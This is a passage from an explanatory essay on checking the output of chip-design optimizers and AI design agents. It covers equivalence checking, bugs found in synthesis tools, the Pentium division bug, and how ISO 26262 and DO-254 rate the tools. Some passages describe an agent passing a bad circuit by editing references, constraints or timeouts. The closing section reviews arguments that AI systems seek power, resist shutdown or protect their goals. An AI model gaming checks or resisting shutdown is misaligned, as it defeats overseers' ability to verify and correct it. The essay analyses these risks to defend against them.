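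These descriptions imply that the agents can go through many rounds of writing, testing and repair without a person directing each step. They don't establish which decisions still need human approval, or how often the agents make mistakes.

The vendors do have an advantage over most developers of AI agents, because they already sell the programs that check the output. The agents call established simulators, timing analysers and equivalence checkers, which apply the same tests whoever wrote the design. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 115 agent systems for chip design, argue that the next tool or engineer in the flow should decide whether to accept an agent's work, rather than relying on the agent's own report of success. For instance, the layout stage should reject an agent's optimized netlist if it fails equivalence checking.

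This works best for steps that begin with a trusted design, and less well when the same agent turns a written specification into RTL and also writes the tests. If the agent misreads the specification, it may build the wrong circuit and then write a testbench that checks for the same wrong behavior, so every test passes in simulation.

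## Checking the optimizer's output with independent tools

When one agent writes both a circuit and its tests, a single misreading can cause errors in both. Conventional chip design reduces this risk by using one program to optimize the circuit and another to check the result against a description that the optimizer didn't write. Engineers then don't have to trust the optimizer or understand how it works. In the same way, anyone can confirm that 641 × 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297 without knowing how somebody found the factors. Checking a circuit takes more work, because the check has to cover every possible input.

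### Asking a solver for a difference

An equivalence checker usually joins the two circuits into a larger one called a miter, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An exclusive-or gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs and gives 1 if they differ. An OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits differ in at least one output. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. Any input it finds is an example of the error. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

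For the simplification of ab + ab′ to a, the miter is

m = (ab + ab′) ⊕ a

The solver has to make m equal to 1, which requires the two sides to differ. If it tries a = 1, ab + ab′ must be 0, so both terms must be 0. But ab = 0 forces b to be 0, and ab′ = 0 forces b to be 1, a contradiction. If it tries a = 0, ab + ab′ must be 1, but both terms contain a, so both are 0. No possibilities remain, so the simplification is correct. If the synthesizer had replaced the formula with b by mistake, the solver would have found a = 1, b = 0, where the original gives 1 and the replacement gives 0.

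The solver did not need to try a value for b, because the value of a determined the result. In a large circuit, deductions like this can rule out huge numbers of inputs at once. To make them, the solver uses a few short conditions for each gate. For a gate x = ab, the conditions x′ + a, x′ + b and x + a′ + b′ must all be true.

Checkers also save work by looking for similar parts inside the two circuits. They simulate both on random inputs, find internal signals that match every time, and use the solver to try to prove each match, working from the inputs towards the outputs. They merge each proven pair into a single signal, so little may remain to check at the end.

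### Registers and the constraints they need

The outputs of a circuit with registers depend on past inputs as well as present ones. Many checkers handle this by matching each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and cutting both circuits at the registers. Each stored value becomes an extra input, and the value the register will load next becomes an extra output. If two matched registers start equal and always load equal values, they never differ, so the checker only has to compare the logic between registers.

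A synthesizer can break this matching by merging registers, moving logic from one side of a register to the other, or giving states new codes. Sequential equivalence checking can handle these changes because it compares how whole circuits behave over time, but it works less well on large designs. In *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking*, Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues, engineers at AMD and Mentor, write that AMD's designs were too big for it. AMD instead required a one-to-one match between the registers in the RTL and the netlist. This requirement rules out some optimizations but keeps the result easy to check.

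Cutting the circuit at its registers can cause false alarms. Feng and colleagues give the example of a four-bit register B that can only hold 0001, 0010, 0100 or 1000. The RTL outputs B for these values and 1111 for any other. The netlist always outputs B, which is correct because the other values never occur. But the checker ignores the logic that feeds B, so it may try an impossible value such as 1011 and report a difference. The engineer can prevent this by adding a constraint that exactly one bit of B is 1.

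A wrong constraint can hide an error. Suppose the netlist inverts every bit of B, which makes its output wrong for all four values B can actually take. If the engineer mistakenly constrains B to 0000, the RTL and the netlist both output 1111, so the checker reports that they are equivalent. AMD therefore used a separate tool, a model checker, to prove that each constraint holds. Some of those proofs were inconclusive until engineers simplified the problem.

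### Why multipliers are hard to check

Zhu and colleagues say that heavy optimization slows a checker down by destroying the matching internal signals, and that exclusive-or gates slow it down by giving the solver little to deduce from. An AND gate's output must be 0 if either input is 0, but an exclusive-or gate's output stays unknown until both inputs are known. Multipliers contain long chains of exclusive-or gates because they add up many rows of bits.

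*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes a benchmark in which solvers compare pairs of circuits, commonly 16-bit multipliers. The baseline solver settled none of the four validation problems. There are also theoretical reasons to expect such checks to be difficult. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) proves lower bounds on the size of the intermediate facts needed to connect the parts of an arithmetic check when it is split in natural ways.

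Better methods make checking much faster. Zhu and colleagues treat exclusive-or gates as equations. For example, x ⊕ y = 1 and y ⊕ z = 1 imply that x = z, which a solver might otherwise discover only after many guesses. On 20 circuits built from 32-bit multipliers, their system without this step finished 7 checks within 2,000 seconds and 19 within an hour. With it, all 20 finished within 2,000 seconds.

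*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to guess the original design of an optimized multiplier. It then picks a verified multiplier of the same type from a library as a reference and checks whether the two are equivalent. In one test, it verified all 64 of the 64-bit multipliers, while the best of three existing tools verified 52 and the worst verified 3. The choice of reference can greatly affect how long the check takes. One multiplier took 3 seconds to check against a reference of its own type, but 5,083 seconds against one with a different final adder.

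Nobody has to trust the neural network, because a wrong guess can waste an hour but can't get a faulty multiplier past the equivalence check.

Finding an error is often much easier than proving there are none. When Chen and colleagues rewired three gates in each 64-bit multiplier, ABC's checker found a difference in 0.05 seconds on average and never took more than 2 seconds. But they kept only faults that random simulation had already exposed, so faults that show up on fewer inputs could take longer to find.

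### Rules learned from bad layouts

Equivalence checking covers the design only as far as the netlist. Sign-off checks then test whether the layout contains the same circuit and whether a factory can produce a working chip from it. Their rules are based on how earlier chips failed.

| Check | Failure behind it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Wires drawn too close together merge during manufacture | Keep a minimum distance between them |
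| Layout versus schematic | A stray piece of metal joins two signals, or a gap cuts one off | The layout's connections must match the netlist |
| Timing | A chip works on the bench but fails when hot or short of voltage | Signals must meet their deadlines in the worst conditions |
| Voltage drop | Cells far from the power supply get too little voltage and slow down | Keep the drop below a limit |

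The charge test that OpenLane ran on the multiplier checks a rule based on a known manufacturing failure. When the factory etches metal with electrically charged gas, a long wire can collect enough charge to pierce the thin insulation of a transistor connected to it. The rule limits the ratio of the wire's area to the area of the transistor's gate. If the limit is 400, a gate of 0.01 square micrometres can have at most 4 square micrometres of wire attached during etching. A router can satisfy the rule by sending part of the wire through a higher layer, which the factory adds later.

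The layout-versus-schematic checker works out a netlist from the shapes in the layout alone, without using the router's record of what it connected. It recognizes transistors from their shapes, traces which pieces of metal touch, and compares the resulting netlist with the intended one.

Voltage drop follows from Ohm's law. If a block draws 0.2 amperes through wires with a resistance of 0.25 ohms, it loses 0.05 volts, or 5% of a 1-volt supply. But the current depends on how many cells switch at once, and somebody has to estimate that. If the estimate is too low, a layout can pass the check and still fail when real software runs on the chip.

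### A legal layout that prints badly

Design rules simplify the physics of manufacturing, so a layout can obey all of them and still come out wrong. A well-known case arose around the 130-nanometre generation of chips. Factories typically printed these chips with 248-nanometre light, a wavelength greater than the width of the smallest features, so light from neighbouring lines on the mask interfered. Factories lit the mask at an angle that gave sharp images of tightly packed lines, but the same lighting could make lines at certain wider spacings print at the wrong width if the focus drifted slightly.

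The minimum-distance rule allowed these wider spacings, and a bigger gap could naturally have seemed safer. Engineers came to call these spacings "forbidden pitches" and added rules against them, or drew extra lines on the mask that were too thin to print but made the light behave as it does for tightly packed lines.

Other bad patterns depend on many shapes at once, so a rule about the distance between two shapes can't describe them. Engineers look for these by simulating how the layout will print and by searching it for patterns that have failed before. The simulation is also a model and has its own errors. Avoiding forbidden pitches was an unstated requirement. The router wasn't gaming the rules when it used them, since it gained nothing from choosing them over other legal spacings.

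### How often synthesis tools get circuits wrong

Checking every result is worthwhile only if optimizers sometimes make mistakes. To find out whether they do, Herklotz and Wickerson wrote Verismith, a program described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (2020). It generates random but valid Verilog, gives it to a synthesis tool and checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. They ran it for 18,000 processor-hours.

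| Tool | Random designs tested | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27.1%) |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 (39.5%) |

These percentages don't measure how often the tools fail on real designs. Random code combines features in ways that people rarely do, and one bug can account for thousands of failures. All 17 of Quartus Prime Lite's failures came from one function. In all, Herklotz and Wickerson reported seven distinct test cases in which Yosys or Vivado built the wrong circuit, and three in which one of those tools crashed.

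One of the Yosys bugs affected the expression 1 >> (w × 6), which shifts 1 to the right by w × 6 places. Only the last three bits of the product should be kept. If w is 4, the full product is 24, or 011000 in binary, so those bits are 000 and the circuit should shift by zero places and output 1. But an optimization in Yosys kept the extra bits, so the circuit shifted the 1 away and output 0.

Newer versions weren't always more reliable. On one set of tests, Vivado 2017.4 failed more often than the two 2016 versions. Herklotz and Wickerson also point out that engineers often skip checks after synthesis, or leave them until late, because the checks take so long.

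In *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022), Lee, Riener and De Micheli tested synthesis programs with random netlists instead of Verilog. They found defects in eleven commands or functions of three open-source tools: ABC, mockturtle and LSOracle. With 5,000 small test circuits for each, the number of failures ranged from 1 to 3,749.

They also looked for a known defect in mockturtle that could leave a loop in a circuit. More than a billion random circuits of AND gates and inverters failed to trigger it. When they also allowed exclusive-or gates, they found it after 8,150 tests, in 1.8 seconds. The developers kept the faulty algorithm alongside a safer one because it gave better results on average when the defect didn't occur, which is sensible only if something else checks every result.

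In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added or removed code in Verilog programs that should not affect the outputs. If the circuits synthesized from two versions behaved differently, the synthesis tool had made a mistake. In five months they reported 15 bugs in Yosys and the commercial tools Vivado and Quartus, and developers confirmed nine as new.

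*Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines* (Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson, 2026) tests a later step. Vivado continues to optimize a circuit's logic while placing and routing it, after most of the checking has finished. The team gave Vivado 57,316 random netlists, and 1,904 of them behaved differently afterwards. They traced these failures to two bugs. AMD has fixed one, in which Vivado replaced a signal that was always 1 with a constant 0. Their method compares only the logic before and after, so it can't detect a mistake in the placement or routing itself, such as two signals assigned to the same switch.

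These are ordinary bugs. None of the studies suggests that a tool made these errors because they improved its score. But bugs and gaming both leave the user with a circuit that looks finished and doesn't work, and an equivalence check would catch the problem in either case.

### Agreement with a wrong reference

A successful equivalence check proves only that a circuit matches its reference. If an engineer leaves the last carry out of the RTL for an adder, a netlist that also lacks it will pass the check.

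The checker also accepts anything the reference leaves unspecified, so it passes the lock controller that unlocks after a fault and the circuit that has lost its redundant registers. Equivalence checking does not consider delays, so it misses wrong timing exceptions.

Equivalence checking also requires someone to write a reference design first. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two sets of Verilog tasks, one scored by simulation and the other by equivalence checking. Equivalence checking was possible for the second set because each task in that set came with a correct design.

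### What independence requires

A checker catches an optimizer's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Verismith's check on Yosys could miss some mistakes because it used Yosys itself to translate the original Verilog for the solver. If Yosys misinterprets an expression, the same error can appear in both the netlist and the translation, and the check passes. Herklotz and Wickerson suggest comparing Yosys's netlist with one from a different synthesizer. Yu and Ren's self-evolving version of ABC, which contained its own checker, raises the same concern.

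Separately written checkers have bugs too. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three commercial equivalence checkers that compare RTL with a program in a C-like language. They found 16 bugs, nine of which made a checker wrongly declare equivalence. In one example, the program converted −1 to an eight-bit whole number, which should give 255. The checker accepted a circuit that output 252. The 252 came from keeping two bits that belonged after the binary point and dropping two from the front. Interpreting a C-like language is a different job from comparing RTL with a netlist, so checkers for netlists may be more or less reliable.

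One remedy is to make the checker produce evidence that a simpler program can verify. If a solver reports a difference, anyone can simulate both circuits on the input it found. If it reports no difference, it can write out a proof as a long list of small steps that a much simpler program can check. Chen and colleagues' system can produce such certificates, both for the multipliers in its library and for the final comparison. The simpler program still can't detect errors in the translation of the circuits into the solver's formulas.

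As with simulator errors, a rare flaw in a checker becomes more dangerous when an optimizer uses the checker's results to guide a long search. The final check should therefore include a test that the search never used, such as the exhaustive simulation of RTLScout's best multipliers.

A checker's independence also depends on what the agent has permission to change. An agent that can edit the reference, the constraints or the list of matched registers can cause a working checker to pass a bad circuit. So can an agent that chooses the time limit, if the flow treats a timeout as a pass.

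### Proof compared with simulation

When a proof isn't available, engineers check the design by simulating it on a limited set of inputs. A 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. At a million pairs per second, testing them all would take about 585,000 years.

Random testing can still show that a fault is probably rare. If a circuit passes 100,000 independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.003% of inputs. For the 32-bit multiplier, roughly 550 trillion input pairs could still give wrong answers. An equivalence proof would rule out all of them, provided that the reference and the checker are correct.

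Cosgrove and colleagues' experiment shows how often engineers may have to settle for less than a proof. Their solver proved equivalence for only 3,475 of the 55,757 designs that Vivado completed. For another 49,897, the evidence was that both versions of the design gave the same outputs for 100,000 random inputs. The solver found every bug, and the simulations run after it timed out found none. The team suggests skipping those simulations and using the time to test more designs.

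Simulation has an advantage over proof because it doesn't need a complete reference. An engineer can boot an operating system on a simulated processor and see it crash, even if nobody has written down everything the processor should do. The crash can expose an error in the RTL itself, which an equivalence check would miss because it uses the RTL as its reference.

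## Faulty chips and the rules for trusting design tools

In 1994 users of Intel's new Pentium processor found that it sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip had a circuit to test its division table, but the circuit compared the table with values that were also wrong. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

### How the Pentium divided

In long division, the hard part is choosing each digit of the answer. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after its three inventors, which works in base 4 and allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit later makes up for it, so the chip can choose digits from a rough look at the numbers. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes each step as

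pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

where d is the divisor, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, pₖ is the remainder so far and qₖ is the digit. In Edelman's example, the chip divides 1.875 by 1. It picks 2, which leaves 4(1.875 − 2) = −0.5. Then it picks −1, which leaves 4(−0.5 + 1) = 2, and finally 2, which leaves 0. The answer is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875.

The remainder must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor, d. At the upper limit, choosing the digit 2 makes the next remainder 4(8/3 − 2)d = 8/3 d, which is still within the range. Choosing 0 makes it 32/3 d, which no later digits can correct.

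When dividing, the Pentium looked up each digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, reports that 16 entries contained 0 instead of 2, though a calculation could reach only five of them.

Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works out what happens when the chip uses a wrong digit. Suppose the divisor is very close to 1.125 and the remainder very close to 3. The chip should subtract 2.25 and multiply the remaining 0.75 by 4, which gives 3 again. If the digit is wrongly 0, the chip subtracts nothing and multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12. The register only covers numbers from −8 to 8, so it stores 12 as −4. That is outside the part of the table in use, so the next digit is also 0. The chip then multiplies −4 by 4 to get −16,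 which the register stores as 0, and the whole remainder is lost.

The resulting error was usually small. In one of the worst cases, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

### A mistake made before the optimizer ran

To save time, the Pentium stored the remainder as two numbers and added only their leading bits when it looked up a digit. The lookup could therefore land one row too low in the table, so the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8. They should have left the top boundary alone. *Intel's $475 million error* concludes that they lowered it too, because the missing entries are exactly the ones this mistake would remove. Pratt had suspected this as well. Intel instead said that a script had left out some entries while copying the table into the hardware design.

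In both accounts, the table was wrong before any optimizer processed it. A minimization program, probably Espresso, then represented the table in as few rows of logic as it could, which was 112.

When Intel corrected the chip, it filled both the missing entries and all the unused ones with 2. This removed a jagged edge from the table, and the new version needed only 74 rows. The corrected design therefore scored better on area than the flawed one, the reverse of specification gaming. If the engineers had declared the unused entries don't-cares, the minimizer might have filled in the missing ones by accident.

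Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, says instead that managers pressed the engineers to shrink the table, and that the engineers relied on a faulty proof that their change was safe. *Intel's $475 million error* casts doubt on this, partly because the array had eight empty rows that the engineers could easily have removed. Even if Colwell is right, people made the mistake, and the optimizer did not exploit anything.

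### Why the tests missed it

About one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong, so a test of a million random divisions would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding the fault. Edelman proves that a calculation can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor's fifth to tenth binary places are all ones.

Pratt estimated that a finished Pentium could do 9 billion divisions in about 75 minutes, so a long random test on real chips would probably have found the division error. But a simulated chip runs far more slowly, and engineers don't have a real one until the design has been made in silicon. Intel's testers discovered the error in May 1994, when the Pentium had been on sale for a year.

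Tests aimed at particular parts of the circuit could also miss the error because, as Pratt points out, nobody writes a test for a table entry they believe the chip can never reach. The built-in test circuit read every entry and combined the results into a checksum. This would have caught a broken transistor but not the wrong entries, because the expected checksum came from the same faulty table.

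Edelman describes two better tests. A program by William Kahan chooses numbers near the boundaries of the table, where mistakes are most likely, and a method by Randal Bryant checks whether the table always keeps the remainder within its limits.

Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* calls IBM's analysis contrived, but Pratt shows that the error rate depends heavily on the data. If small whole numbers are each reduced by one millionth, so that 5 becomes 4.999999, dividing one by another produces a relative error of at least one in a million about once every 400 divisions. A failure rate measured on random inputs can therefore be very different from the rate on the inputs people actually use.

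### Formal proof at Intel

Harrison (2001), in *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms*, cites the division bug as one of the errors that led Intel to use formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Kaivola and Narasimhan, in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier*, describe one such proof of both the multiplier and the logic that rounds its results.

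By the time of the Core i7 processor, Intel had replaced testing with formal proof for the part of the chip that carries out calculations. Kaivola reports in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine* that formal verification went from one-off research projects to routine engineering in about ten years.

Arithmetic suits this approach because, unlike most parts of a chip, it has a reference that nobody on the design team wrote. An international standard, IEEE 754, defines the correct result of a division down to the last bit. Trying to prove that the Pentium met that standard would have exposed the error in its division table, whereas a proof that the chip matched the table would have succeeded.

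### How often the first chip works

When a manufactured chip has a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and manufacture it again, which engineers call a respin. The main public figures on respins come from a survey that the Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens, which sells design and verification tools. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents who worked on ASICs and similar chips had first-silicon success, meaning the first version was good enough to go into production.

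| Edition | First-silicon success | How participants were recruited |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

From 2010 to 2020 the rate stayed between 30% and 33%, apart from the dip in 2018, according to Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*.

The change in recruitment makes the long-term trend uncertain. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that earlier editions drew on industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site, while later ones used a company that supplies qualified participants. Siemens advises against comparing exact values across the break because the pool of respondents changed, even though the recurring questions kept the same wording. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional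 Verification Trend Report* (2024), however, describes the 2024 sample as a random selection from purchased lists.

The fall from 14.4% to 5% is between two editions of the survey that used the same method. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the 2024 edition had 597 participants and the 2026 edition 604, of whom 320 worked on ASICs and similar chips. Five percent of 320 is only 16 people, but the margin of error for a random sample of 320 would be about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the 2026 sample has a particularly large share of people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are difficult chips, and some questions in the 2024 survey went unanswered unusually often.

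Some respins are also planned. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes a Synopsys executive as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. The question is only about how many manufacturing runs the chip needed before production, so a planned second run counts the same as an emergency one.

Siemens also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells products for finding these faults. It says it left its customers out of the older samples to avoid bias, but it wrote the questions and analysed the answers.

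### Design errors, wrong specifications and tool errors

Survey participants can select several types of flaw that contributed to a respin. The options in Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020) include logic or functional flaws, clocking, paths that are too slow or too fast, power consumption and firmware. Logic or functional flaws have remained the most common answer, and SemiWiki puts their share at about half in an earlier edition. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that this share was stable or falling in 2024, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were rising.

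A separate question covers the root causes of the functional flaws. The choices are a design error, a change in the specification, an incorrect or incomplete specification, a fault in a reused internal block, and a fault in an external block or testbench. Siemens reports that design errors were the most common cause in the 2022 edition, followed by the two specification problems. The answers overlap, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. The Synopsys executive's claim that 70% of respins are "design errors due to changes in the spec" seems to combine two separate answers.

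Neither question offers "error in a design tool" as an answer. An engineer whose synthesizer built the wrong logic would probably report a logic flaw, and a wrong timing exception might appear as a path that is too slow. The survey therefore can't show how often tools cause respins, though it suggests that people's mistakes and unclear requirements cause a large share of them.

Siemens does not blame the recent fall on a single cause. Its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that more failures now come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security. The finished product may fail even when every block is correct and every formal proof succeeds, because nobody stated a requirement that involved several blocks at once.

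### Rating a synthesis tool under ISO 26262

Faults matter most in chips that control cars and aircraft. In Foster's 2020 survey, 42% of ASIC projects and 40% of FPGA projects followed a safety standard. These standards include rules for deciding how much a team can trust its software tools.

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, gives each software tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team can be highly confident of preventing or detecting the malfunction, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

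Together, the ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 is always TCL1. For a tool rated TI2, the level has the same number as the detection rating, so TD3 leads to TCL3. A higher level means the tool needs more evidence to support its use, so the name is misleading.

A synthesis tool can put an error into the netlist, so its impact is TI2. Its confidence level then depends on what the team does with the netlist afterwards:

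| Tool and later checks | Impact | Detection | Level | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizer, then a few simulations | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |
| Synthesizer, then extensive simulation of the netlist | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| Synthesizer, then an equivalence check of every netlist | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| Equivalence checker with no later check | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

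The detection ratings are judgements, and another team might justify different ones. But the equivalence check can move the same synthesizer from the most demanding level to the least demanding without any change to the synthesizer's code, because the check would catch its mistakes.

The last row shows that the team must also rate the equivalence checker, because a faulty checker can fail to detect an error. The team could add further checks, such as simulating the netlist, or qualify the checker. Qualification can rely on the tool's good record in earlier projects, an assessment of the vendor's development process, tests of the tool, or its development to a safety standard. For the most safety-critical products, ISO 26262 favours the last two.

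### Independent assessment under DO-254

Under DO-254, the standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, the team first identifies the tool and its purpose, then asks whether anyone will independently assess the tool's output. If so, the tool needs no further assessment. If not, the next steps depend on how critical the hardware is, whether the tool creates or verifies the design, and whether the tool has a relevant history of use. Some tools then need qualification.

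Teams commonly assess synthesis and layout tools independently by testing the finished hardware against its requirements. They can assess a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements of the real chip. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 20-152A (2022) adds that the assessment must cover enough of the tool's output, so a handful of tests would not be sufficient.

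The Pentium's built-in test did not meet the requirement of independence. It was a separate circuit, but it took its expected answers from the table it was testing. Comparing the chip's divisions with correctly calculated results would have been an independent test of the table.

### A correct tool with an incomplete objective

Both standards are mainly about tools that malfunction. The synthesizer does not malfunction when it merges three redundant registers into one, because it keeps the function that the RTL describes. The netlist passes an equivalence check, and the team can rate the synthesizer TCL1 even though the chip has lost its protection against radiation.

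Other parts of ISO 26262 may catch the problem. The team has to show that the chip's safety mechanisms detect or control enough random hardware faults. It can support this with fault injection, in which engineers flip bits in a simulated netlist. Flipping the single remaining register would change the output immediately. Foster's survey lists fault injection among the tasks that safety projects may find most challenging.

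The standards do have a remedy, but it works only if the team states which faults the chip must survive and tests the netlist after optimization. Fault injection on the original RTL would miss the problem, because that version still has three registers and a working voter. The tool's rating doesn't reveal the problem either, because the tool made no error.

The same gap exists for wrong timing exceptions, because qualifying a timing analyser does nothing to check the declarations that engineers give it.

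### Rules for AI-based design tools

Engineers already use AI to check chip designs. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using it beyond pilot projects, although only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The most common uses are finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analysing how much of the design the tests cover. A model that writes tests does not change the circuit, but it could still be rated TI2 for impact, because a missing test can leave an error undetected.

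Some of the usual ways to qualify a tool work badly for language models. Under ISO 26262, a good record counts only if the team uses the tool for a similar purpose and under similar conditions, and the evidence applies to a particular version. If a vendor updates its model every few months, the team has to keep building a new record. The same prompt may also produce different code on different days, so passed tests are weaker evidence about the next answer than they would be for a conventional synthesizer. Checking every output avoids both problems.

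Two newer documents deal with AI and safety, but neither replaces these rules. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI systems that run in road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognizes pedestrians. If an agent writes the RTL for a conventional brake controller, no AI runs in the car, so the agent is a development tool and the tool rules of ISO 26262 still apply. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, does cover the use of AI to develop safety functions, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements.

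Under the existing rules, a team could therefore give a design agent the most lenient rating, TCL1, if it checks all of the agent's work thoroughly. But if the agent's permissions let it tamper with the check, the team would have to restrict them before claiming TD1.

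## Whether narrow optimizers develop broader goals

Restricting an agent's permissions stops it from tampering with a check, whatever its reason for trying. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable system would have such reasons even if its goal were narrow and harmless. On this view, a powerful enough program for shortening wires might try to get more computers or stop people from switching it off. Placers and synthesizers have shown no sign of this in decades of use, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the argument applies to them.

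### The argument from instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with something else. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share several such goals "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It has a reason to take over other machines, because more computing power would improve its play. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would play less chess if it preferred checkers.

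This argument assumes that the system chooses actions in the world by how well they serve its goal. Omohundro says it makes no difference whether the system uses neural networks or genetic algorithms. But a placer that uses either method can only move cells, so it can't act in the world.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues more carefully that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival, better technology and more resources, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. The argument for survival applies to goals that extend into the future, but a placer's objective covers only the layout it is working on.

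Even an agent with a modest goal could seek more resources. Bostrom imagines one that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. A timing repair tool that worked this way would meet every timing constraint and then look for more computers to confirm that it had. OpenROAD's repair command instead follows a fixed procedure and stops when it can't fix a path.

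Critics accept parts of the argument but doubt that it leads to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help most people with their goals, yet few rob banks. Showing that power would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone disempower humanity.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers which choices an agent's desires would tend to favour if they were random, and finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later, but not towards survival or resources as such. An agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time by improving itself first. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but adds that we often can't say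 which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but a placer doesn't have that chance.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are models with states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

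Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so its optimal policy is to end up in the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could achieve from it across many possible reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three rooms. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for shutdown and 3/4 for the best of the three rooms, so the agent has more power if it stays on. Their theorem extends this to larger models: if one set of long-run outcomes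 contains a copy of another, then under certain conditions at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

"Most reward functions" refers to a count of rearrangements like those 24, not to the probability that engineers will choose such a reward. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see the current state, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. If the model doesn't include shutdown as a state, the theorem doesn't predict that agents will tend to avoid it.

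### Keeping chip area free

AlphaChip's task fits this kind of model because AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a grid. Suppose the grid is a row of five squares. Macro A takes up one square, and macro B, placed next, takes up two neighbouring squares.

| Square for A | Positions left for B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |

There are 12 possible layouts. If we assign them 12 different scores in every possible order, the best layout has A in square 1 in 25% of cases and in square 3 in 17%. An optimal placer would therefore tend to put A at an end, where it leaves more room for B.

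In a placement task, the closest thing to power-seeking is keeping chip area free. An actual scoring function can easily outweigh this tendency, for instance if a block has wires to both sides and belongs in the middle. The theorem can't be used to predict whether the placer would protect its server, because the model's states are layouts, which don't include the server.

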